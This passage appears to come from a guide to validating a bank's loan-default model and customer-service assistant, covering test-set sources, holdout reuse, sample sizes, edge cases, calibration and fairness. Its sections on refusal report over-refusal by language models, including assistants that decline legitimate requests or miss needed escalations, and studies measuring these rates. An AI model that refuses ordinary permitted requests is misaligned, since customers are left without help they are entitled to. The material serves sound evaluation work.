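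Payzun and colleagues recommend defining correct, acceptable, incomplete, unsafe and escalation-worthy behaviour before choosing any metric. Defining these can expose disagreements about policy. If a customer writes "You've charged me twice, this is a joke", the complaints department might want the assistant to open a ticket, while the digital team might want it only to explain the charges. They have to agree before anyone can score the assistant's reply.

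### Where test cases come from

No single source of cases is enough for either of the bank's systems.

| Source | Loan-default model | Assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed holdout | Past loans set aside before training | Past customer questions that the digital team never reads | Same period and same data faults as the builder's cases |
| Later data | Loans made after the training data end | Questions from the weeks after the last change | Loan outcomes take up to a year to appear |
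| Purpose-written cases | Applicants at the limits of the lending policy | Questions written by complaints staff and lawyers | They do not show how often a fault will occur |
| Production samples | Recent applications | Conversations from a pilot | Few exist before launch, and most are routine |
| Synthetic cases | Altered copies of real applications | Conversations with a simulated customer | They may not resemble real customers |

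A sealed holdout gives the fairest comparison with the builder's own score. The validator should draw it before development starts and store it where the builder cannot open it. But sealing it does not remove faults in the source data, such as the hardship codes.

A validator can use later data to test whether the system still works when conditions change. But in December 2026, the newest loans the validator can fully score for the loan-default model date from about December 2025.

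Production samples have realistic wording and frequencies, but as Payzun and colleagues point out, new systems have few production records. Random samples also contain few rare cases. If 2% of conversations concern a customer's death, a random sample of 300 will contain about six. For unlabelled text, Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a common solution, which is to convert the text into embeddings, group similar texts and sample from every group. The validator can then take 30 conversations about a death, but has to give them their true weight of 2% when estimating the overall failure rate.

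Synthetic cases are easy to produce, and the right response is often known in advance. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe how NatWest tested an assistant that questions customers in distress and routes them to the right team. They built simulated customers from historical cases, which produced realistic, labelled conversations. They report that the assistant classified historical cases 30.6% more accurately. *Large-Scale ChatBot Validation Through Customer Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) bases its simulated bank customers on real transactions and reports that these closely match real customers in personality and conversation topics.

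Language models tend to write longer and tidier questions than people do. In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) measured the difference while preparing training data for a banking assistant. Real questions averaged 9.9 words, and those a language model generated in a single step averaged 19.6. Having the model rewrite its questions in customers' style reduced the average to 8.9 words, but the wording remained less varied than in real questions. Synthetic questions can therefore resemble real ones on average and still leave out the customers whose questions cause trouble. The validator should check them against a sample of real questions and not estimate failure rates from synthetic questions alone.

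Public benchmarks cannot replace these sources, partly because the vendor's model may have seen the questions in training.

### How reuse spoils a test set

Suppose the digital team builds 20 versions of the assistant, each right 90% of the time. It tests them all on the same 1,000 cases and keeps the one with the highest score. The standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The chosen version will therefore score about 91.8% on the test cases but about 90% on new ones.

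In practice the 20 versions would share a language model and get many of the same cases wrong, so the inflation would be smaller. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the inflation falls by half, to about 0.9 points.

A validator who knows that there were 20 versions can correct for this kind of selection. The correction is harder if the team reads the failures, changes the instructions and tests again, because each new version then depends on what the test set revealed about the last one. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose software that stands between the developer and the holdout and limits how much each test reveals. For every version that the developer submits, their algorithm, called Thresholdout, does the following:

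1. It compares the version's average score on the training data with its average score on the holdout.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, such as one percentage point, it returns only the training score.
3. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout score with a small random error added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds a little random noise to the threshold. For a version that scores 94.0% in training and 93.6% on the holdout, it would normally return 94.0%, so the developer learns only that the two scores are close. For a version that scores 97% and 92%, it would return a figure near 92% and use one unit of the budget. The developer can ask a very large number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting, which means that a model fits its development data better than new data.

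With the constants in Dwork and colleagues' proof, guaranteeing that 100 answers are within five percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence, would take a holdout of more than five million cases. A bank with a few hundred test questions for an assistant can't get that guarantee, but it can still use the idea. The simplest way is to tell the builder only whether the system passed and to limit the number of attempts. Five pass-or-fail answers have at most 2⁵, or 32, possible sequences. The chance that the test result for the next version is misleading is therefore at most 32 times what it would be for a version chosen without any feedback.

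It is unclear how much harm ordinary reuse of a test set does. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites reassuring evidence, including an analysis of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting. One explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements over the best result so far, so they learn little else from the test set.

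Allouah and Duchi show that this protection can weaken when a test has several criteria, because a new version can be the best in many ways. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set must grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the required size in the first case and multiplies it by ten in the second.

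They also set out to exploit the feedback from four collections of language-model tests. The 90th-percentile gap between scores on reused and fresh cases averaged 8.4 percentage points across the collections when the feedback covered individual tasks, and 4.1 when it covered only the overall score. Their entry ranked first on the reused cases but not on the fresh ones in 95% of trials with task-level feedback and 49% with overall scores. They made thousands of submissions to each collection, far more than a bank's digital team would, and leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Commercial developers do select their best results, however. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that multiple submissions to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, favoured large companies that could enter many versions and keep the best.

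The bank's validator could keep one set for the final decision and use it only once. After an earlier round, the validator can describe the type of fault without revealing the question, for example by reporting that the assistant misses complaints about joint accounts. Cases that the builder has seen are still useful for checking that old faults have not returned, but they no longer count as unseen. Writing and labelling 300 new cases to replace them, at ten minutes each, takes 50 hours, nearly a third of the 170 hours that the validation team in the earlier example had for each important model.

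### How many cases a claim needs

A test without failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *f* gives the 95% upper bound that Ahmadi Achachlouei uses for tests without failures:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate that the test cannot rule out |
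|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For large *n* the bound is roughly 3/*n*. A validator who tries the ticket tool 12 times without a problem therefore cannot rule out that it fails one time in five. If the bank wants to claim that the assistant reveals another customer's data in fewer than 0.1% of attempts, it needs almost 3,000 cases without a leak, which is a good reason to automate that test. The formula also assumes that the validator drew the cases at random from the kind the claim covers.

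A low overall failure rate can hide a serious problem in one group. If an assistant fails in 12 of 1,200 test conversations, a validator who separates the Spanish conversations from the others might find that most of the failures are in Spanish.

| Group | Cases | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,200 | 12 | 1.0% | 0.6% to 1.7% |
| In Spanish | 60 | 6 | 10.0% | 5% to 20% |
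| All others | 1,140 | 6 | 0.5% | 0.2% to 1.1% |

The estimate for Spanish speakers is imprecise, but even the low end of its interval is far above the overall rate. A validator who examines many groups will find some that look bad by chance, so it is better to choose the groups beforehand. Chance probably doesn't explain this result, though. If the true failure rate were 1% in every group, a group of 60 would have six or more failures only about once in 30,000 tests.

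*HealMed* (2026), a study of medical questions in nine languages, found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. GPT-4o refused only 0.44% of the questions overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. With 400 answers per language, these two languages accounted for 14 of its 16 refusals.

Rewording a question many times adds much less evidence than writing the same number of new questions. Suppose the validator takes 13 questions, writes 23 versions of each and sees no failure in all 299 cases. If the assistant always gets either every version of a question right or every version wrong, the validator has tested only 13 independent cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 21% instead of 1%. If the correlation between versions of one question is 0.5, each case provides 1/(1 + 22 × 0.5), or one-twelfth, as much information as an independent one. The 299 cases are then equivalent to about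 25 independent cases, and the bound is roughly 11%. Ahmadi Achachlouei likewise counts variants of one test case as a cluster. Paraphrases do show whether the assistant's behaviour depends on wording, so the validator should report them separately, by question.

### Answering, refusing and escalating

An assistant can decline a legitimate request, which researchers call over-refusal, or answer a request that it should have declined. *OR-Bench* (2024) introduced the first large test of over-refusal, with 80,000 prompts. It described refusal as a "false binary" because a system can often respond safely without either refusing or fully complying.

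For a bank, the most important alternative to answering or refusing is escalating to a person. The assistant should answer a question about the overdraft fee and refuse to reveal someone else's balance. If a customer doesn't recognise a payment, the assistant should escalate, because the customer may have a legal right to dispute it.

Two recent evaluations treat referral to a person as a separate outcome. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) classifies conversations as a success, a partial success, a failure, an appropriate transfer to a person, or an appropriate statement that the request is out of scope. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests models that review treatment recommendations for cancer patients. Some recommendations are only partly supported by evidence and should go to a clinician. The study counts it as an error if a model rejects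 these recommendations or accepts them without the necessary caveats.

The right outcome depends on the organisation's policy, and the validator should question the policy too. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) includes instructions for an assistant at a fictional bank. If the assistant can solve the problem but the customer asks for a person, it must first try to help, and it may transfer the customer only after the fourth request. An assistant that follows this rule would pass a test based on it, but at a real bank, a customer trying to dispute a payment might give up after the second request.

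Now suppose the validator tests the bank's assistant on 1,000 requests.

| Right response | Assistant answered | Assistant refused | Assistant escalated | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer (500) | 475 | 25 | 0 | 5% |
| Refuse (300) | 9 | 291 | 0 | 3% |
| Escalate (200) | 40 | 0 | 160 | 20% |

The assistant gave the right kind of response 926 times, or 92.6%. But it failed to escalate one in five of the requests that needed a person (95% interval: 15% to 26%). If the bank decided beforehand to accept at most 2% of escalations being missed, the assistant is unfit for launch, whatever its total score. The nine wrong answers also need individual review, because revealing one customer's balance to another is much worse than giving an opinion about shares. The table shows only whether the kind of response was right, so some of the assistant's 475 answers may still contain the wrong fee.

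The total also depends on the mix of cases. If 90% of real requests need an answer, 6% a refusal and 4% a person, the same assistant would choose correctly 94.5% of the time. An assistant that answered everything would score 90%. With 50,000 conversations a month, the bank's assistant would mishandle 400 of the 2,000 customers who needed a person. It would also wrongly refuse 2,250 customers and rightly refuse 2,910, so 44% of its refusals would be mistakes even though it refuses only 5% of legitimate requests.

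### What studies of refusal have found

The evidence is mixed on whether validators can measure only one of the two refusal errors and infer the other. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models whose weights are public, most of them small or several years old. The share of harmless requests that a model refused ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and was almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with how often the model complied with harmful ones. The model that refused 40.70% of harmless requests still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found almost no correlation (−0.10) among 72 models, which refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average.

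*SSP-Bench* (2026) found the opposite. Models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.84. Some recent Qwen models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of harmless questions. The choice of models may explain part of the difference, since weak models can both answer harmful prompts and refuse harmless ones, hiding a trade-off among stronger models. A correlation across dozens of models cannot reveal either error rate for the one assistant the bank will deploy.

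The choice of test questions affects the measured refusal rate at least as much as the choice of model. One version of Llama, Meta's family of models, refused 11.12% of harmless prompts in one of Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, 4.22% in another and 2.80% in a third. The same version refused a prompt whose writer expressed pride in being Jewish, and a later version refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A bank's assistant could wrongly refuse a customer who asks about an account for a religious charity, and its average refusal rate over all customers would barely change.

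Katerenchuk and colleagues tested three models on 258 banking questions from three institutions. Each question came with five retrieved passages. For some questions, the passages did not contain the answer, so the right response was "I don't know". Their base model gave that response to 4.3% of the questions, their trained version to 12.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 20.2%. They consider 4.3% unsafe and 20.2% too cautious, but a refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model declined the right questions. In a separate comparison of training methods, the model trained with their preferred method declined 13.2% of the questions, and only 56% of those 34 refusals were correct. They acknowledge that common retail questions dominate the test set and that rare cases are underexplored. The people who built the model also ran the test, so a bank should repeat it on its own questions.

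Medical studies show how much one model's refusal rate can vary. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, refused three of the 610 mental-health conversations in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), or 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 refused ten others, and the remaining 18 models refused none. But in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found that Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions, depending on which of eight biomedical tests it took. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in the text tests.

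How the tester counts refusals can change the ranking. On 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Fable 5 had the lowest score of the four models (79.7%) when refusals counted as errors and the highest (96.6%) when they were excluded. The second figure would be misleading if the model had refused mainly hard questions. That does not seem to have happened, since the other three models all answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed or refused. It would still be fairer to score every model on only the questions that Fable 5 answered. Both figures matter to someone deciding whether to deploy a model, because a refusal leaves the user without help.

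Some systems reroute questions to another model instead of refusing them. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 health questions into Fable 5's web interface between 9 and 12 June. A safety filter rerouted 243 of them (48.6%) to an older model, and another 21 answers broke off partway. The filter rerouted 32 of 36 questions about cancer but only 5 of 19 about mental health. It rerouted "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" but let the main model answer the same question about high blood pressure. Anthropic had said that rerouting affected fewer than 5% of sessions across all uses. Adiniaev and colleagues did not record whether the older model answered, so the 48.6% is not a refusal rate.

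Okonkwo and colleagues used the same model through its API and found no sign of rerouting, since all 1,945 refused items were still labelled with Fable 5's name. A bank should therefore test the vendor's model through the connection its own assistant will use, and record refusals, rerouted requests and answers that stop partway separately.

Escalation has received less attention than refusal. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* tested four models on 227 real patients' questions. Depending on the model, 74% to 89% of responses explicitly or urgently referred the patient to medical care, and the referrals became more urgent as the cases did. A high referral rate is not enough to show that a system escalates appropriately, because a system that sends everyone to a person never misses an escalation. The bank's validator therefore needs test cases that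 should not be escalated as well as ones that should.

### Finding edge cases systematically

Testers can find edge cases more reliably by going through each input and rule and asking what happens at its limits, when it is missing, and when it conflicts with another. If they only list the unusual cases that come to mind, they will probably miss the same ones the builder missed.

| Kind of case | Loan-default model | Assistant |
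|---|---|---|
| Boundary value | An estimated default probability of exactly 10% | A complaint on the last day allowed |
| Missing input | No recorded income | "It happened again", with no account or date |
| Invalid input | Negative debts | A payment dated 31 February |
| Rare group | Applicants without a credit-bureau record | Customers writing in a second language |
| Out-of-scope request | A loan for a small business | A question about a tax return |
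| Conflicting sources | Different incomes on the form and the payslip | Two fee schedules with different overdraft fees |

Tests at boundary values can catch faults that ordinary cases miss. One of the faults in Ahmadi Achachlouei's synthetic scorecard affected only applicants whose utilisation was exactly 0.8. The specification put them in the highest range, but the deployed software put them in the middle one, which lowered their estimated default probability by 4.6 percentage points. A thousand random applicants might include nobody at exactly 0.8. The faulty software also still declined such an applicant, so the validator has to compare the estimated probabilities as well as the lending decisions to find the fault.

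Ahmadi Achachlouei derived the 40 test inputs from the specification. They include each boundary, the closest numbers the computer can represent on either side of it, and every type of missing or invalid value. One version of the software had passed an earlier, less complete set of inputs but failed on seven of these 40.

Faults can also depend on combinations of inputs, such as a missing income together with a joint application. Six inputs with five states each give 15,625 combinations. A set of 25 well-chosen cases can include every pair of states from any two inputs, and a person can check that many by hand. These cases could still miss a fault that needs three particular states at once.

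The validator can find rare groups by counting the training cases in each group, then write extra test cases for the smallest ones. Groups that the builder removed from the data, such as the borrowers without a bureau record in the earlier lineage example, need particular attention. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also recommend testing under conditions that were rare in the development data.

Out-of-scope requests are easy to write, and models vary widely in how well they handle them. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) instructed 20 models to act as 21 specialised assistants, then asked each assistant questions within its role and 3,351 general-knowledge questions plainly outside it. On average, the models failed to refuse 12.24% of the questions outside their role. In English, one large model accepted 99% of the questions within its role and refused 99% of those outside it.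 A small model also accepted nearly all the questions within its role, but refused only 25% of those outside it. A third refused almost every question outside its role, but also 27% of those within it.

Three people checked the questions within each role, and Lei and colleagues kept only those on which all three agreed. That made scoring reliable but removed the borderline questions, which are the ones a bank's complaints and legal departments would need to discuss.

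Realistic out-of-scope requests are often less obvious. In *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), simulated colleagues ask a workplace agent follow-up questions that are relevant to its task but that it lacks the information to answer. The agent should admit this, ask for clarification or stop. An equivalent test for the bank's assistant would have a customer get a correct answer about the overdraft fee and then ask whether the fee will rise next year.

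The validator also needs legitimate requests that look suspicious. *CLINIC* (2025) builds medical examples from alarming words, such as "kill" and "overdose", by using them in harmless questions, for instance about killing bacteria. A bank could do the same with words such as "fraud", "stolen" and "laundering". The system should answer questions like "How do I report a stolen card?" and "Why do you ask about money laundering when I open an account?"

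Conflicting or false documents test whether the assistant notices a problem in what it retrieves. The validator can put two conflicting fee schedules in a test copy of the search index and ask about the overdraft fee. If the dates show which schedule is current, the assistant should use it; otherwise it should escalate. The language model may not object by itself. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models false medical evidence, some of it hazardous. A language-model judge found no refusals in 1,600 sampled answers, and the false evidence often misled the models. False information in a bank's fee schedule is less dangerous than false medical evidence, but it is also less likely to look wrong.

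### When a predictive model should not decide

The loan-default model cannot refuse a request, but the bank can let it abstain from a decision and refer the application to a loan officer. The model can then make the same two errors. It can refer applicants it could have assessed reliably, which wastes the officer's time, or decide on applicants it should have referred.

Referring every applicant close to the cutoff to an officer, for example those with an estimated default probability between 8% and 12%, achieves less than it seems to. With the bank's earlier figures, a loan earns $160 on average if the true probability is 8% and loses $160 if it is 12%. If the estimates are accurate, a wrong decision in this range costs the bank at most $160 on average, which may be less than the cost of the officer's time.

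Abstaining is more valuable where the estimate is unreliable. In the lineage example, borrowers without a bureau record or a recorded income had dropped out of the bank's training data, and 15% of them had defaulted. The model might estimate 7% for a similar applicant because it was not trained on such borrowers. If the true probability is 15%, the bank loses an average of $400 on the loan. Referring applicants with missing records would catch this case, but referring only those with estimates near the cutoff would not.

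The validator should report how many applications the model refers, how accurate it is on the rest, and whether it refers some groups much more often than others. They should also check what the loan officers do with the referred cases. If the officers can see the estimate of 7%, they may simply approve the loan. The validator can test this by hiding the estimate from the officers in a random half of these cases and comparing their decisions.

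## Testing a predictive model someone else built

Once the validator has loans the builder has never seen, the tests of the loan-default model can follow a rough order. Reading and arithmetic come first because they take little effort and can make later tests pointless. For example, if they show that the model predicts the wrong thing, the validator doesn't need to measure its accuracy precisely.

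| Test | What it can detect | What it misses | What the validator needs from the pack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Unsuitable inputs, label or method | Coding errors | Purpose statement, label definition, design choices |
| Reproduction | Unrecorded steps, results that depend on luck | Faults that the builder's code repeats every time | Code, environment, training data |
| Re-implementation | Differences between specification and deployed software | Mistakes in the specification | Full specification, access to the deployed version |
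| Challenger model | Needless complexity, missed patterns | Faults in data that both models use | Training and test data |
| Discrimination and calibration | Poor ranking, estimates that are too high or low | Errors that cancel out in the total | Estimates and outcomes for unseen loans |
| Weak segments | Poor estimates for one kind of borrower | Segments that nobody recorded | The same, with borrowers' characteristics |
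| Sensitivity | Large jumps after small changes | Estimates that are steady but wrong | A copy of the model to run |
| Fairness | Groups that fare worse | Groups on which the bank has no data | Group membership, or an estimate of it |
| Outcomes analysis | Estimates that fail after launch | Good applicants whom the bank declined | Stored estimates, decisions and repayments |

### Inputs, label and method

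A model is conceptually sound if its data, design and assumptions suit its use. For the loan-default model, the validator might start with the label. The bank counts borrowers as defaulting once they are 90 days behind, and its 10% cutoff is based on a loss of $7,200 for every default. If a third of these borrowers later catch up and repay in full, the bank earns its usual $800 on them. The average loss on a "default" is then about $4,533, and the break-even probability rises to 800/(800 + 4,533), or 15%. Even if the model estimated the risk of 90-day arrears perfectly, the bank would decline profitable applicants with estimates between 10% and 15%. Accuracy tests would not reveal the problem, because they use the same label.

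The validator should also ask whether each input ought to raise or lower the estimate. Sudjianto and Zhang prefer inputs whose effect has a consistent direction, such as income, since higher income generally means less risk. If estimated risk rises with income over some range, the builder should be able to explain why. The builder should also give a reason for choosing the method, and the highest score is a weak reason if they tried nothing simpler.

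### Running the model again and writing it again

If an analyst can rebuild the model from the evidence pack, the builder recorded every step. The validator can then retrain the model several times with different random seeds, the starting numbers that determine how the software splits the data and samples from it. Sudjianto and Zhang check whether performance stays similar across these versions. The validator can also count the decisions that change, because two versions can have the same overall accuracy and still disagree about 3% of applicants, whose loan decisions then depend on the seed.

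Re-implementation means rewriting the scoring software from the specification, without looking at the builder's code, and running both versions on the same inputs. When the results differ, either version may be wrong, or the specification may be ambiguous. Errors in deployed software can be expensive. *Software validation and artificial intelligence in finance* (Bakkar, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) describes a trading firm that lost over $400 million in 2012 when new code behaved unexpectedly for 45 minutes.

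The inputs for this comparison have to exercise every part of the software. Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, ran 15 investment strategies through five programs that simulate past trading. All five programs agreed exactly when there were no trading costs. Once costs were included, the difference in total return stayed below 0.75 percentage points for 12 strategies but reached 3.71% for one that traded heavily. Yin and colleagues also found seven undocumented defects, including a program that silently divided the user's commission rate by 100. A validator who compared the programs only at zero trading cost would have found no differences. Likewise, testing the loan-default model only on applicants with complete records cannot reveal a fault in how it handles a missing income.

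The comparison can also be faulty. In an early version of the test suite that Ahmadi Achachlouei built for the synthetic scorecard, the deployed software reused the reference code, so both contained the same mistakes. In a later version, the comparison never ran the deployed software and passed it every time. Both versions had passed all their own checks. The validator can guard against this by planting an error in a copy of the model and confirming that the comparison detects it.

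### A challenger model

A challenger model is a second model for the same task, which the validator uses to judge the first. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend comparing a model with both simpler and more complex ones. A simpler challenger shows whether the model's complexity is justified, and a more complex one shows whether the builder missed a useful pattern.

Suppose the validator fits a logistic regression to the same training data as the builder's gradient-boosted model and applies both models to 10,000 past loans, about a year's lending. The models agree on 9,400 of them. Of the other 600, the builder's model would approve 300, of which 24 defaulted, and the logistic regression would approve the other 300, of which 27 defaulted. At $800 per repaid loan and a $7,200 loss per default, the first 300 earned $48,000 and the other 300 earned $24,000. The builder's model therefore earned $24,000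 more, but the whole difference comes from three defaults, which could easily be due to chance.

Agreement between the original model and the challenger is limited evidence that the original is sound, because both learned from the same table. If high-risk borrowers are missing from that table, both models will underestimate the risk of similar applicants. A challenger trained on data that the validator extracted separately takes longer to build but can expose this fault.

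### Discrimination, calibration and weak segments

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank risky borrowers above safe ones. The usual measure is the AUC, defined in the section on data lineage. Some banks instead report the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1, so an AUC of 0.75 is a Gini of 0.50.

Accuracy is a poor measure when one outcome is rare. In *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services*, Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025) used a set of card transactions of which 99.83% were legitimate, so a model that flagged nothing would have been 99.83% accurate. When they altered the inputs to their own model, its accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 99.8%, but its precision (the share of flagged transactions that were fraudulent) fell from 97.6% to 54.1%.

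A model with a cutoff needs accurate probabilities as well as good ranking. If a coding error halved every estimate, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but an applicant with a 16% risk would appear to have an 8% risk and get the loan. The validator therefore checks calibration by adding up the estimated probabilities for a set of loans and comparing the total with the number of defaults.

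In the following example, the model estimated a 5% probability for every loan.

| Borrowers | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 3,600 | 180 | 158 | 4.4% |
| Self-employed | 400 | 20 | 45 | 11.3% |
| All | 4,000 | 200 | 203 | 5.1% |

The model's total looks excellent, but its prediction for the self-employed was off by 25 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation of the number of defaults in that group is √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.4, so the model missed by 5.7 standard deviations. The true spread is wider than 4.4 because a recession hits many borrowers at once. But a bad year should have hurt the employees too, and they did slightly better than expected.

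The bank expected to earn $400 on each loan to a self-employed borrower, or $160,000 in all. It lost $40,000 instead.

Summary measures can hide this. The Brier score averages the squared difference between each estimate and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, so lower is better. For the 400 self-employed borrowers it is 0.104. If the model had estimated their true rate of 11.25%, the score would have been 0.100, only slightly better. A calibration plot, which groups loans by estimated probability and shows each group's actual default rate, would show these borrowers as a single point, almost exactly where it should be.

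Validators therefore have to break the results down by type of borrower. Sudjianto and Zhang start with known characteristics such as loan type or credit score, then use software to group similar borrowers and look for high error rates in groups nobody had thought to define. They also compare errors on training data with errors on new data. If the error rate for self-employed borrowers is high on both, the model is probably too simple or lacks an input that matters for them. If it is high only on new data, the model has probably memorised the few self-employed borrowers in its training data.

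### Small changes to the inputs

A decision tree treats everyone on one side of a split alike. If many of the loan-default model's trees split at a monthly income of $3,000, an applicant who earns $2,999 might get an estimate of 11% and one who earns $3,001 an estimate of 8%. The validator can look for such jumps by changing each applicant's income by 1% and counting how many decisions change. The validator can also make changes that should not matter, such as reformatting a date, and check that every decision stays the same.

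The size of the change to a model's inputs affects what the test can show. Okpala and colleagues gave random new values to the numerical inputs of a credit-risk model and saw its accuracy drop from 93.4% to 79.1%. They concluded that the model may be vulnerable to shifts in its inputs. But any model that relies on its inputs will do badly when they are random, and always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 78% of these loans. The bank would learn more by lowering everyone's income by 5%, as a mild recession might.

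### Fairness

A validator can compare how often the model declines different groups, how often it wrongly declines people who would have repaid, or how well its estimates are calibrated for each group. The measures can conflict even when the model makes no mistake. Suppose it gives every applicant an estimate of either 5% or 20%, and both figures are right for both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
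|---|---|---|
| Applicants with an estimate of 5% | 900 | 600 |
| Applicants with an estimate of 20% | 100 | 400 |
| Applicants who would repay | 935 | 890 |
| Of these, declined at the 10% cutoff | 80 (9%) | 320 (36%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated for both groups, but people in group B who would have repaid are four times as likely to be declined. Inputs that better separate those who repay from those who do not could narrow the gap. Otherwise the bank has to decide which differences it can justify, and it should settle this with its lawyers before anyone sees the results.

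These comparisons require data on group membership, which lenders often lack. Validators may have to estimate it from names and addresses, and errors in those estimates can make differences between groups look smaller or larger than they are.

### Outcomes analysis

Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what borrowers later did. Before launch, the validator can approximate this by testing the model on loans from a later period than the training data. After launch, the bank has to keep the estimate it used for each decision, because recalculating old estimates with a newer version would hide the earlier version's errors.

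Even a complete record covers only the people who got loans. If the model estimates 16% for applicants whose true risk is 7%, the bank declines them and never learns that the estimate was wrong. To find out, it could approve a small random sample of applicants whose estimated risk is just above the cutoff. For 200 applicants with an average estimate of 12%, the model predicts 24 defaults, and the bank should expect to lose $32,000. If only 14 of them default, the model probably overestimates their risk. The bank would also be lending to people it expects to struggle, so it should keep the loans small.

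### Four faults and the tests that miss them

Ahmadi Achachlouei's synthetic scorecard shows why one good test cannot replace the others. A score of 600 means the odds that the borrower will repay are 50 to 1, and every additional 20 points doubles the odds. The cutoff of 550 therefore means a default probability of about 10.2%, close to the bank's own cutoff. Earlier sections described three of the four faults below.

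| Fault | Tests that miss it | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong weight in the deployed software raises a score from 536 to 561, so a decline becomes an approval | Any test of the builder's own correct copy | Comparing a re-implementation with the deployed version |
| The software puts a utilisation of exactly 0.8 in the wrong range, which lowers the estimated risk by 4.6 points but leaves the decision unchanged | Comparing decisions only; random applicants | Comparing estimates at every boundary |
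| One segment has 45 defaults against 20 expected | Comparing the code with its specification | Calibration by segment |
| A study of an input lacks the figures needed to judge its effect on different groups | Every calculation on the figures supplied | Asking what evidence the conclusion needs |

The last fault concerns the applicant's district, which the model uses as an input. The developer's study counts applicants in each district but does not show which groups live where or how using the district changes approvals. Suppose 500 applicants live in the north and 500 in the south, and the model declines 10% of those in the north and 30% of those in the south. If 300 of the applicants belong to a minority and are spread evenly over both districts, the model declines 20% of the minority and 20% of everyone else. If all 300 live in the south, it declines 30% of them and 16% of everyone else.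 The district counts are the same in both cases, so a validator cannot tell from them whether the input is fair.

Ordinary software found the faults in the first two rows but reported nothing about the other two, which are the kind a language-model agent might find by reading the developer's documents.

### What an AI agent would have to add

A bank that introduces an agent into validation will often digitise its records and automate its tests at the same time. If it then compares the result with the old manual process, the agent gets credit for improvements that ordinary software made. Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes comparing the agent with a deterministic baseline instead, meaning a fixed set of tests that uses no language model and always gives the same result for the same inputs. The agent works on top of this baseline under the following rules:

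- It gets credit for detecting a fault only if the baseline missed it. If it explains a fault the baseline has already reported, it can get credit only for saving time.
- False alarms, unnecessary requests for evidence and acceptance of a developer's false statement all count against it.
- A missing or unusable answer counts as missing every fault in that case.
- If an ordinary test could have caught something the agent found, the bank adds that test to the baseline for the next round. The agent gets credit for the discovery once.

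To check the scoring, Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote five scripted policies, simple programs that imitate ways an agent might behave. One gave the right answers. Of the other four, one repeated the baseline's report, one asked for more evidence in every case, one reported harmless differences as faults, and one accepted the developer's statements. Under simple scoring, these four tied, with three of the five planted faults each. But the baseline had already found those three, so under the new rules all four scored zero detections. The new rules also distinguished the four by recording other errors, such as one policy's 12 unnecessary actions and another's acceptance of all three of the developer's false statements.

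Once the baseline included a test of calibration by segment, the policy that only repeated the baseline's report scored four out of five under simple scoring. The policy had not changed, but a bank using simple scores might have concluded that its agent was improving.

The agent also has to pay for itself. If *C* is the extra fixed cost, *N* the number of validations that share it, *c* the extra cost of each validation apart from staff time, and *r* the cost of an hour of staff time, the agent must save more than

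*h*\* = (*C*/*N* + *c*)/*r*

hours per validation. With *C* = $100,000, *c* = $100 and *r* = $150, the break-even point is 67 hours for 10 validations, 34 for 20 and 14 for 50. The validation team in the earlier example had 170 hours for each of its ten important models. To pay for itself within a year, the agent would have to save about 40% of that time, after subtracting the hours people spend checking and correcting its work. Ahmadi Achachlouei would accept the saving only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above the break-even point.

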